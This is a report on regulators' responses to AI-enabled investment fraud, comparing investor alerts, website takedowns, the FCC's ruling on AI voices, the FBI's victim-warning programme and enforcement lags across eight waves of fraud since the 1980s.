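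British law would create a larger financial risk. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the biggest social media and search companies will have to run systems that keep users from seeing fraudulent paid adverts and quickly remove any that are reported. Ofcom, the communications regulator, will be able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which for Meta is about as much as the disputed $16 billion. Ofcom is unlikely to impose the maximum, since the offence would concern only British users. Parliament left Ofcom to decide which companies the duties cover and to write a code of practice, and the duties have still not started three years after the Act passed.

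### Do scam sites return faster than regulators remove them?

ASIC removes scam websites itself rather than waiting for platforms to act. *Australia and New Zealand Sound Alarm on AI-Powered Investment Scams* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that it removed 11,964 investment scam and phishing websites in 2025, up from 6,270 a year earlier. Removals then sped up. Crowdfund Insider's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) Warns of Generative AI* puts the total since ASIC began removals at more than 33,400 websites and adverts, well over half of them in the year to June 2026.

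Chmiel takes the 90% rise in removals in 2025 as a sign that fraudulent sites are multiplying faster than regulators can remove them. That may be true, but the rise alone cannot show it, because removals also increase when a regulator hires more staff, gets better software or receives more reports. The number of scam sites online is roughly the number launched each day multiplied by the days each one lasts. If fraudsters launch 33 a day and each lasts 30 days, about 1,000 are online at once. If regulators cut that to ten days, the number falls to about 330, even if fraudsters still launch 33 a day. ASIC's totals measure neither how many sites fraudsters launch nor how long each one lasts.

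Replacing a site is cheap, and AI is making it cheaper. A captive worker in Cambodia had heard that a copied trading platform cost a little over $200. At that price, fraudsters could have replaced all 11,964 sites for about $2.4 million. Australians reported losing A$837.7 million to investment scams in 2025, so that cost would deter hardly anyone. Removing sites is worthwhile mainly because it can interrupt a fraud before a victim sends money.

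Scam adverts are harder to find than scam websites. Fraudsters use "cloaking", which shows a harmless page to some devices or locations and the scam to others, so a platform's reviewer may never see what the victim sees. New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority found 110 scam adverts on Meta's platforms in one day, while ASIC removed just over 1,100 social media adverts in all of 2025. These counts come from different countries and methods, but they suggest that regulators reach only a small fraction of the adverts.

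### An old telephone law and AI voices

Telephone regulators responded to AI voices without needing a new law. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. On 8 February, less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered AI-generated voices. The ruling took effect at once. Callers who use such voices generally need the recipient's consent, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately.

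The FCC could move quickly because it was interpreting a law Congress had already passed. It had also opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November.

The ruling has a limited effect on investment fraud. The "bond traders" who phoned Karen were people, as far as she could tell, and they called after she had entered her number on a form. The ruling does not cover WhatsApp messages, and foreign fraudsters who already break investment law have little reason to obey telephone law.

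Even in the New Hampshire case, the FCC based its penalties on older rules against disguising a caller's number. It fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried them, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' identities more carefully. A fraudster abroad could ignore a fine like the consultant's, but he would still need a company like Lingo to connect his calls to American telephones.

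## Do investor alerts work?

Gatekeeper duties take years to write, and most of the new ones have not taken effect. Investor alerts come sooner, and they have accompanied every wave of fraud since the 1990s. Their effect is hard to measure, because a person who reads an alert and hangs up on a salesman isn't included in complaint counts. The best evidence comes from experiments and from an FBI programme that contacts victims while the fraud is still under way.

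### The same advice since 1998

FindLaw's *Cold Calling Alert* is a June 1998 version of the SEC's leaflet on telephone sales. FindLaw's *Internet Fraud* copies an alert the SEC wrote after its October 1998 sweep of paid stock promoters. The SEC, FINRA and the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial regulators, issued their joint warning about AI on 25 January 2024 (NASAA, 2024). NASAA published *Sorry, Your Adviser May Be a Fake* in September 2026.

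| | Cold calls, 1998 | Internet, 1998 | AI, January 2024 | AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check registration | Ask the state regulator about the broker and the investment | Ask the state regulator and NASD, and search the SEC's company filings | Search the official register, then compare contact details | Confirm that the person or firm is registered |
| Resist hurry | Never buy on a telephone pitch alone | Distrust posts that urge a quick purchase | Distrust high-pressure selling and check urgent pleas | Do not act immediately |
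| Clues in the pitch | The broker won't send written information | One person may be posting under many names | The caller asks you to keep it secret | Awkward phrasing, odd facial movements, reluctance to meet |

In all four, the regulators treat a guaranteed return as a sign of fraud. The SEC titled one section of its internet alert "New Medium, Same Old Scam", and neither the scams nor the core advice has changed much.

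The registration check has lasted because it relies on a record that the fraudster usually does not control. But scammers quote the names and licence numbers of real businesses, so investors now also have to contact the firm through the details on the register, not those in the advert. A 2024 alert from FINRA and its partners told investors to compare a firm's phone number or website with the one in its official disclosure. NASAA's 2026 tip on registration left this step out, so an impostor using a real adviser's name could pass the check.

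### Clues that AI removes

NASAA wrote in 2026 that typing errors no longer help people identify scams. The Ontario regulator's investor website, GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, also says that AI can clean up the broken language and strange fonts of older scams. Yet in WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, an FBI agent in Baltimore still listed grammatical errors among the signs of a fake crypto platform.

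Errors on a site are still a warning sign, but their absence is no longer reassuring. Suppose that 60% of scam sites once contained obvious errors, compared with 5% of genuine sites (both figures are invented). Finding no errors would then have more than halved the odds that a site was a scam. If AI lowers the rate for scam sites to 5% as well, an investor learns nothing from finding no errors.

A strange voice is also becoming a less reliable warning sign. FINRA's *Protecting Your Investment Accounts From GenAI Fraud* says a fraudster can make a credible voice clone from a three-second recording. NASAA still lists awkward phrasing and unusual facial movements as warning signs. People who learn to look for such glitches may trust a fake more if it has none.

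NASAA also tells investors to search the web for the company and the person, because such searches often expose false names and phone numbers. This worked best when a search for an invented firm returned nothing, but ASIC found that fraudsters now fill the results with their own articles and reviews. The FBI's *Investment Fraud Scheme Involving Cryptocurrency and Travel to Europe* (2026), an alert from 1 December, therefore recommends more than a superficial search. It warns of criminals who pose as European venture capitalists, with websites full of fake partnerships, fake awards and AI-generated biographies.

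The same criminals negotiate with American start-ups for months and then invite the founders to Amsterdam or Barcelona to sign. NASAA's clue, reluctance to meet in person, may help investors spot a captive worker in Myanmar posing as a woman in Singapore, but not fraudsters who expect to make enough to pay for a flight.

The SEC's 1998 advice to avoid brokers who refuse to send written information has probably aged worst, because a chatbot can write a prospectus in seconds. The Baltimore agent also suggested looking up when a website's address was first registered. That advice holds up better because the date comes from an outside record, though a fraudster can buy an old address.

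### The Ontario experiment

The Ontario Securities Commission and a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, ran an online experiment to test how much AI adds to a scam and whether warnings help. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* describes the experiment.

Researchers gave more than 2,000 Canadians a hypothetical $10,000 each to invest across six offers in a simulated social media feed. The offers covered cryptocurrencies, exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like a single share) and advice services such as AI trading algorithms. They included genuine investments, conventional scams and scams the researchers had improved with widely available AI tools. Some participants read general guidance on spotting scams before seeing the feed. Others had a simulated browser plug-in that flagged "high-risk" offers as they appeared.

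Participants invested 22% more in the AI-enhanced scams than in the conventional ones. The guidance cut investment in scams by 10%, or 5 percentage points, and the plug-in cut it by 31%, or 17 points.

Those figures imply that participants without help put about 55% of their money into scams, since 17 is 31% of 55. On $10,000, that is roughly $5,500, compared with about $5,000 with guidance and $3,800 with the plug-in. For every $100 that went into a conventional scam, $122 went into an AI-enhanced one. If the warnings worked equally well on both kinds of scam, guidance would reduce the $122 to about $110 and the plug-in would reduce it to about $84, so only the plug-in would more than offset the advantage that AI gave the scammers.

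None of these amounts can predict real losses, because nobody could lose anything. Real adverts find one victim among many thousands of viewers, while these participants had come to invest and put over half their money into scams. The differences between groups are more informative than the levels, but they have limits too:

- The 22% depends on how crude the conventional scams were. A gang that already employed a good writer would gain less from AI.
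- The participants who read guidance used it within the same session, so the result does not show what they would remember a month later.
- The experimenters knew which offers were scams. A real plug-in would miss new ones and flag some honest firms, and if it caught only half the scams, its effect might fall to about 15%.
- The test stopped at the advert. A browser plug-in may never see the phone calls or chat messages that follow.

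### Confidence and checking

People's confidence that they can spot scams may make alerts less effective. Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* reports an FCA survey from November 2026 in which 62% of British adults said they could identify an investment scam that used AI. Only 49% thought they could tell whether a video or recording of a well-known person was AI-made.

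| | Under 35 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Would check that a firm has FCA authorisation before investing | 38% | 73% |

Among people under 35, 74% thought they could spot an AI scam, and 56% believed they had seen an AI-generated investment promotion in the past year.

The survey did not test anyone's ability, so some of the confident people may be right, but other research gives reasons for doubt. Financial Planning's *Highly confident investors struggle to detect fraud, FINRA finds* describes one such study from the United States. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* reports that 95.2% of victims of "It's Me" fraud, in which a caller poses as a relative, said they had thought nobody would fool them. Victims were also more confident before the fraud than non-victims were, although they had to recall that confidence after losing money.

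The gap in checking matters more than the gap in confidence, because AI has weakened the advice to check the register less than any other advice. But these answers only show what people say they intend to do. Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, more than any younger group. Older people often have more to lose, but the figure still suggests that these intentions offer limited protection.

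### How long a lesson lasts

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested whether a few minutes of teaching could protect people from investment fraud. They randomly divided 1,976 American adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, one read the same information, and one got neither. Everyone then saw two fraudulent offers, adapted from real ones, and one genuine offer from a large brokerage. They rated how likely they were to invest in each, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10 (extremely likely).

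| Group | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offer |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 |

Without the lesson, people rated the frauds slightly above the genuine investment. The lesson made them much warier of the frauds but only a little warier of the genuine investment, so it did more than discourage investing in general.

Six months later, people who had received one lesson were no longer better at spotting fraud than those who had received none. But half of the taught participants received a reminder after three months, in the format they had not yet seen, and this group was still warier of the frauds at six months.

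The benefit was greatest among people with more financial knowledge and stronger reasoning skills. Six months later, less knowledgeable people who had only read the text rated a loss on the frauds as less likely than did people who had received no teaching. A written alert on a regulator's website may therefore be least helpful to people with little financial knowledge, who need it most.

The lesson's content should remain fairly useful against AI-enabled fraud. It covered five techniques: promising huge returns, claiming expertise, saying that many others have already invested, creating urgency, and offering small favours so that the target feels obliged. Investors can look for these even in messages with no spelling mistakes. But a romance baiter may use none of them for weeks, and by the time the investment comes up, the victim sees the baiter as a friend.

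One field experiment came closer to real fraud. Researchers selected people without asking for their consent, with help from the US Postal Inspection Service and a commercial company, according to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*. Volunteers from the fraud call centre of AARP, an association for older Americans, phoned these people with a warning. The researchers then tried a mock phone scam on the same people, according to Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*.

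Burke and colleagues report that past fraud victims who had been warned were better at resisting a mock scam two to four weeks later, particularly when it was the scam the volunteers had described. The result is encouraging because the participants did not know they were being tested, but past victims may listen to a warning call more closely than other people would. A Japanese study argues that a warning works only if people think it through, which favours a conversation over a leaflet.

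Surveys support the same conclusion, though less firmly. FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* found that people who already knew about scams were less susceptible when they encountered one, but this may be because careful people read more about fraud.

### Lists of bad firms

Many regulators also publish the names of suspected frauds. The FCA issued 1,716 warnings about unauthorised firms in the year to March 2023, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA issues 1716 warnings about unregistered firms*. Naming a firm avoids vague advice, but the warning may soon be out of date. The FCA cautions that unauthorised firms often change their names and that a firm missing from its list may still be a scam.

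An investor who searches the warning list and finds nothing could easily take that as a good sign about the firm. The register of authorised firms is safer to consult, because a firm's absence from it is a reason not to invest. Fraudsters can start new companies faster than regulators can add them to the warning list, but they cannot easily get one onto the register.

The other weakness of alerts is timing. Finance Magnates reports that 80% of inquiries to the FCA about possible crypto scams came from people who had already invested. That figure probably overstates the problem, since people who checked first and backed out had less reason to contact the FCA. Still, those who had already invested found the FCA's help too late.

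A warning can also appear next to the investment itself. OTC Markets, the successor to Pink Sheets, still puts a skull and crossbones beside the ticker symbols of stocks it has doubts about, and its *Policy on Stock Promotion* extends the icon to its data feeds and social media. The icon reaches investors who have never looked for an alert. Fake trading platforms have no equivalent warning because the fraudster designs the page.

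### Warning people in the middle of a fraud

In January 2024 the FBI, with help from the Secret Service, started Operation Level Up to find people who are currently sending money to fake crypto investments. Agents email the victims and then phone them. One Baltimore agent told WMAR-2 News that he had also called victims' workplaces.

| | Victims contacted | Unaware of the fraud | Estimated savings | Savings per victim |
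|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to February 2025 | Over 5,000 | About 76% | $318 million | About $64,000 |
| 2025 | 3,780 | 78% | $226 million | About $60,000 |

The high share of victims who were unaware of the fraud shows that general alerts had done little to help this group. People who recognised the fraud from an alert would have stopped paying before the FBI found them, so this share doesn't show how well alerts work for investors in general.

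The FBI's examples include a man who was about to cash out $750,000 from his pension and a woman preparing to sell her house to invest $500,000. In 2025 agents also referred 38 victims to specialists for suicide intervention.

The savings are an estimate of the money victims had planned to send. Some would have run out of funds, failed to get a loan or realised the truth without the FBI's call, so the true saving is probably lower. The FBI cannot reach every victim at once, so it could test the effect by calling them in random order and comparing what people sent while waiting with what others sent after a call. The programme almost certainly saves some victims large sums, since three-quarters of them did not know they were losing money.

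But its reach is small. The estimated savings for 2025 equal about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to crypto investment fraud that year. The FBI notified about ten victims a day, while it received about 200 complaints a day about investment fraud of all kinds. In November 2026, the FBI's director said that the wider campaign against scam centres had warned more than 11,000 Americans and prevented over $690 million in losses (Justice Department, 2026).

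Unsolicited official warnings also look like scams. One woman who had met a scammer online thought the FBI's warning email was fraudulent and went on to invest more than $3 million in all, she told WMAR-2 News. Her suspicion was reasonable, because regulators tell people to distrust unexpected messages and fraudsters often impersonate officials. Inquiries to the FCA about people impersonating it rose 38% in the period Finance Magnates covers. The FBI advises people to check a purported FBI call with their local field office, just as regulators advise people to check brokers.

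A warning can do little once the money is gone. An agent who had phoned about 60 victims knew of only one who got any money back.

### Timing, delivery or content?

In the Ontario experiment, the plug-in was about three times as effective as the guidance. This could be because it warned people at the moment of decision, or because it flagged a particular offer while the guidance described scams in general. The AARP experiment suggests that being specific matters, since people were best at resisting a scheme when they had already heard about that same scheme, even weeks earlier.

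There is separate evidence on the timing of warnings. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings on simulated scam calls and found that people acted on them. The test ended when the caller asked people to press one, so it could not show whether a warning would stop someone from handing over bank details later in the call.

*Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the signal most clearly linked to paying. The correlation is among job scam victims, not investors, and the study calls for experiments with cooling-off periods. Still, it suggests why advice not to rush has limited value. Someone being rushed by a caller is unlikely to remember a leaflet, but a bank can delay the payment.

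A vague warning can fail even at the moment of payment. Karen, the former police officer from Belfast, paid despite her bank's warnings, after two callers had spent days winning her trust. A warning would probably have worked better for her on the day she saw the deepfake advert, before she had anything to lose by heeding it.

The wording of a general alert matters less than how many people see it in time. If one investor in 20 read an alert shortly before encountering a fraud, and it cut what they invested in it by the 10% seen in Ontario, total losses would fall by only 0.5%. Bad wording can still do harm if it teaches people to trust a pitch because it has no spelling mistakes.

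Banks and crypto exchanges are best placed to settle the question because they see both the payment and the receiving account. They could randomly vary whether a customer sees a general warning or a warning about the specific problem with that account, and whether it appears when the customer adds the payee or just before the money leaves. Comparing later fraud reports across the four groups would separate the effect of timing from the effect of content, which the Ontario experiment could not do.

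## Lag times and enforcement tools compared

Regulators need only a few pages of text to issue an alert. They need evidence against somebody to sue, and usually a proposal, a consultation and a vote to write a binding rule. Responses to a new kind of fraud have often not arrived in that order. In 1995, for example, the SEC sued over an internet scheme more than three years before it opened an internet unit.

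### Eight waves side by side

The dates in the table follow these definitions:

- Start: the earliest use of the channel for investment fraud that a court case, study or official record describes.
- Alert: a regulator's first public warning about fraud through that channel.
- Case: the first lawsuit, criminal charge or order against a named person or company. Trading suspensions do not count, because they accuse nobody.
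- Unit: the first team with the job of tackling that kind of fraud.
- Rule: the first binding rule aimed at that kind of investment fraud, dated from when it took effect. General laws on telephone calls and commercial email do not count.
- Fall: the first drop in some count of the fraud, whatever the cause.

Times in brackets are measured from the start. An asterisk marks a date that is uncertain or depends on a choice, and "by" means "no later than".

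| Wave | Start | Alert | Case | Unit | Rule | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone boiler rooms | 1983* | By February 1989* (up to 6 years) | By September 1988* (up to 5 years) | 1988 (5 years) | January 1990 (7 years) | 1991 (8 years) |
| Online newsletters and message boards | September 1994* | By October 1998* (up to 4 years) | March 1995* (6 months) | July 1998* (almost 4 years) | None | None |
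| Email stock spam | January 2004* | Before the start* | 2007* (3 years) | None | None | January 2007* (3 years) |
| Crypto token sales | 2017* | July 2017 (months) | September 2017 (months) | September 2017 (months) | China: September 2017 (months). UK: October 2023 (6 years) | None |
| Crypto pump groups | May 2017* | February 2018 (9 months) | March 2021* (almost 4 years) | None | UK: October 2023* (6 years) | Early 2018, on one exchange* (under a year) |
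| Stock tips on social media | December 2019* | Unknown | By late 2021* (2 years) | None | None | None |
| Chat groups promoting Nasdaq shares | January 2025* | Unknown | March 2025* (2 months) | September 2025 (8 months) | December 2025 (11 months) | None |
| Deepfake adverts and fake AI platforms | 2022* | April 2023 (4 to 16 months) | April 2023* (4 to 16 months) | February 2025* (2 to 3 years) | None | None |

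The starting dates are the least reliable part of the table. Penny stock brokers went national some time between 1983 and the mid-1980s, so their lags could be two or three years shorter. The earliest known token sale frauds are the ones regulators sued over, so the lags for token sales are probably too short.

The choice of start date matters most for social media. According to the SEC (2026), Steven Gallagher began promoting stocks on Twitter in December 2019 while selling them. Thomas Renault's data show suspicious price jumps from October 2014, and starting there would lengthen the lag to the first case from two years to seven. But Renault could not separate manipulation from ordinary excitement. Similarly, Nasdaq's figures on suspicious Chinese listings go back to August 2022. If chat groups were already behind some of those, the first case took more than two and a half years, not two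 months.

Other dates depend on what counts as the same fraud. The 1995 internet case concerned a lottery whose promoters also used telephones and fax machines. The SEC created its internet unit in 1998, but GAO noted that the unit's chief had been coordinating the agency's response since 1995. California's 2023 order against Maxpread involved an AI avatar that played an invented executive. If only deepfakes of real people count, the first case is the Morocoin suit of December 2025, three to four years after the start.

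Email has no alert lag because, according to GAO, the SEC's website already warned about mass emails by March 1999, years before stock spam became common. Regulators had warned about stock promoters in general for so long that it is hard to identify the first alert about promotion on Twitter or WhatsApp.

### Faster alerts, but not faster lawsuits

Alerts have probably become quicker, though only five waves have a usable figure. Alerts took up to six years and up to four years in the two oldest waves, and at most 16 months in the three since 2017. With so few waves, the two oldest would have the two longest lags one time in ten even if lag were unrelated to date. The early figures are also upper limits, because an earlier alert, such as a leaflet or press release, may have disappeared.

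The time regulators took to bring a first case shows no steady trend over time. One of the quickest was the internet case of 1995, and one of the slowest was the McAfee crypto case of 2021. In the quick cases, regulators could identify the defendant. Maksim Zaslavskiy was a businessman in Brooklyn. The men accused of selling China Liberal shares had accounts with American brokers, and prosecutors charged them seven weeks after the price collapsed. By contrast, spammers hid behind other people's computers, and pump organisers used aliases.

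This explanation does not fit the boiler rooms, which had offices, licences and telephone numbers. Regulators were still slow to act, more likely because they were short of staff and because the lack of published prices made excessive markups hard to spot.

Binding rules have come faster where the authority already had the power to make them. China banned token sales within months, and Nasdaq tightened its listing standards within a year of the China Liberal crash. Where a legislature had to act first, the wait has not shortened. Congress passed its penny stock law in October 1990, and most of the disclosures became compulsory 27 months later. Australia passed its framework in February 2025, and the main starting date is 25 months later. Britain's duties on scam adverts will have taken more than three years, even if they start early in 2027.

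Roughly six of the seven years in the table for the cold call rule had passed before the SEC proposed it in February 1989. The rule took effect 11 months later.

Lying to sell an investment was already illegal in all eight waves, so in some of them a new rule would have added little. The lack of a new rule therefore does not always mean that regulators were slow.

### What held regulators back

Unclear legal powers delayed the later stages of cases more than the start. The SEC sued Zaslavskiy within weeks of its first statement on tokens, but he disputed for a year whether securities law applied to him. In the Atlas Trading case, a judge dismissed the charges, and prosecutors spent 19 months getting them restored. For pump groups, though, uncertainty over which agency was responsible probably delayed the first case.

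A shortage of investigators was a problem mainly in the first two waves. According to GAO, NASD had one person doing market surveillance for penny stocks in 1988 and ten by 1991. It roughly doubled its anti-fraud investigators over the same period. When GAO surveyed the states a decade later, many officials said they had at most five people to enforce all of their securities laws.

Foreign operators and unknown senders have become the main obstacles since then. Both often appear in the same case, as in Morocoin and Cryptoaiml, where the SEC sued only companies.

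| Obstacle | Where it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Unclear legal powers | Token sales, pump groups, social media stock tips |
| Few investigators | Boiler rooms, online newsletters |
| Foreign operators | British boiler rooms, BitConnect, chat groups, fake AI platforms, romance baiting |
| Unknown senders | Email spam, pump groups, deepfake adverts |

These obstacles call for different remedies. Hiring more staff helps with a backlog of complaints about known brokers, but it would not reveal who owns a Telegram account.

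### How long an SEC case takes

The lag to the first case includes both the time before anyone at the agency notices the fraud and the investigation, which is long in itself. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019), citing the agency's inspector general, reported that in the 2018 financial year the SEC took 25 months on average from opening a matter to starting an enforcement action, against a target of 20. The SEC filed 49% of first actions within two years, against a target of 65%. These figures are eight years old and cover every kind of case, but the SEC still says that fraud cases can take two years or more.

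Most of the schemes in the table end long before that. A Telegram pump lasts minutes, one of Jonathan Lebed's trades lasted about a day, and a spam campaign ran for a few days. The Morocoin clubs operated for about a year. If the SEC had opened an investigation on their first day and worked at the 2018 average, it would have sued a year after they closed. An investigation of ordinary length could have interrupted only one of these schemes, Stratton Oakmont, which lasted seven years.

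The one legal deadline applies after SEC staff send a Wells notification, a letter telling someone that the staff may recommend charges against them. Under the U.S. Code, the staff then have 180 days to sue or to tell the head of enforcement that they will not, with exceptions for complex cases. This covers only the last stage of an investigation, and the 180 days cannot start until the staff have identified someone to notify.

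Urgent cases can go much faster, and the PairGain and NEI Webworld cases each began within a month of the fraud.

### Fewer cases in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has brought fewer cases since AI-enabled fraud became widespread. It filed between 583 and 862 enforcement actions a year from 2018 to 2024 (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, 2026, *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*). The 2025 total was the lowest in at least 20 years, according to the lawyers Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, and the SEC (2026) reported a further fall in November.

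| Financial year to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ("standalone") cases | 303 | 235 | −22% |
| Follow-on proceedings, mostly to bar people after a court case | 69 | 113 | +64% |
| Cases against companies that filed reports late or not at all | 84 | Not counted | |
| Published total | 456 | 348 | −24% |

The published totals are not quite comparable because the 2026 figure leaves out late filers. The standalone figures are the best guide to new work, and they fell by almost as much.

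The SEC says it is deliberately bringing fewer enforcement actions. Its current leaders think the agency used to pursue high case counts, for example by bringing 95 cases since 2022 over firms' failure to keep business messages. The number of fraud cases could therefore have held steady while the total fell. Huffman and colleagues, consultants at the Brattle Group, estimated that securities offerings accounted for about a quarter of the 60 actions from April to June 2026, or about 15 cases, some of which will not have involved fraud.

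The SEC also has fewer enforcement staff. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that the enforcement division is budgeted for 1,178 staff in 2026, down about 17% from 1,424 in 2024. That is still roughly twice the 600 it had in 1986, according to Remapping Debate's *SEC*, but its workload has grown faster. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in 2025, or about 177 for every new case it filed. It closed 1,095 matters without a case that year.

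Huffman and colleagues counted 153 actions in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. If that count is nearly complete, more than half of the year's 348 actions came in the last three months, which include September, traditionally the busiest month. The date of a first case therefore partly reflects the agency's calendar, so differences of a few months between waves in the lag table mean little.

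The date an enforcement unit was first formed does not show that it was still working when the next wave of fraud arrived. In July 2026 the SEC formed a Retail Fraud Working Group to build cases on offering fraud, pump-and-dumps and market manipulation. Finance Magnates' *SEC Brings Back Its Retail Fraud Squad After Years Dormant* describes it as the return of an earlier team.

### What each tool reaches

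Enforcement tools differ in which of a fraud's four steps they affect (reach, trust, payment or cashing out) and in whether regulators must know who is behind the fraud to use them.

| Tool | Step | Identity needed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor alerts | Trust | No | No fall that anyone has tied to an alert |
| Removal of websites and adverts | Reach | No | Fraudsters replace sites cheaply, and nobody has measured a fall |
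| Trading suspensions (email spam, 2007) | Cashing out | No | Spam fell, but the fall began earlier, and some spammers chose other stocks |
| Rules for brokers (cold call rule, 1990) | Trust and payment | No, but the seller needs a licence | Complaints fell 79% in two years, and fraud moved to shares above $5 |
| Expulsions and industry bars | Reach | Yes | The number of penny stock brokers halved, and some Stratton staff carried on elsewhere |
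| Account closures by an exchange (Bittrex, 2017) | Cashing out | No, an account is enough | Pumps there fell from 44 a month to under five, and continued on other exchanges |
| Asset freezes and seizures | Cashing out | No, an account is enough | The government recovered about 70% of the China Liberal sales |
| Criminal charges | All four | Yes | The spammer Alan Ralsky's indictment came after most of the fall in spam |
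| Bank refunds (UK, 2024) | Payment | No | Scam transfers fell about 21%, while uncovered payments abroad rose |
| Raids on scam compounds | Trust | No, a location is enough | New compounds appeared deeper inside Myanmar |

The three clearest falls in fraud followed the cold call rule, the Bittrex ban and the British refund rule. Each restricted a business that fraudsters had to use, and none depended on finding the fraudsters. Some fraud continued outside the reach of these measures, respectively in stocks priced above $5, on other exchanges and through payments abroad. Only the British case has an estimate of how much fraud moved, which was at most a little over half of the reduction.

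Controls on a business may look more effective than other tools partly because they are easier to study. They start on a known day and apply to a known group of firms, so researchers can compare the months before and after. The effects of alerts and prosecutions are harder to measure, because anyone may read an alert at any time and a prosecution may deter people who never appear in any record.

Seizures did the most for victims in the China Liberal case, and they worked without arrests. Lawsuits usually recover money much later. In fiscal year 2026, the SEC returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 harmed investors, an average of roughly $2,900 each. The money came from cases of every kind, often over violations committed years before.

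Trading suspensions are fast, but each stops trading in only one stock. By late February, the SEC had made 14 suspensions of Asia-based stocks, at least one of them in the previous financial year. It counted 13 in the 2026 financial year, so it can have added very few after late February.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Eight waves are too few to show a trend with confidence, and they are not independent. The same agency led the response to most of them, some methods and people moved from one wave to the next, and earlier rules still applied to each new wave. For example, the penny stock rules were still in force when email spam arrived, which is one reason spammers avoided brokers who made recommendations.

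Nearly all the records are American. Those for Britain and Australia mostly cover their newest measures, and those for China cover one ban. American regulators publish their cases in detail, so their lags are easy to calculate. A country without such an archive could have acted faster or slower with no record of it, so the lags in the table are weak evidence of how it would respond to AI-enabled fraud.

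Market downturns also make it harder to isolate the effect of enforcement. The decline in penny stock complaints overlapped with a weak stock market in 1989 and 1990, complaints about internet fraud levelled off around the crash of 2000, and pumps on Bittrex collapsed as the crypto boom was ending. Comparing exchanges helps to separate the effect of the Bittrex ban from that of the market, but there is no similar comparison for the other two cases.

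The choice of waves biases the comparison in two opposite directions. It leaves out frauds that regulators stopped within weeks, since these rarely became famous, and so makes regulators look slower than they are. It also leaves out frauds that no regulator ever noticed, which makes regulators look faster than they are. Nobody knows how many of either kind there were, so we cannot tell which bias is larger.
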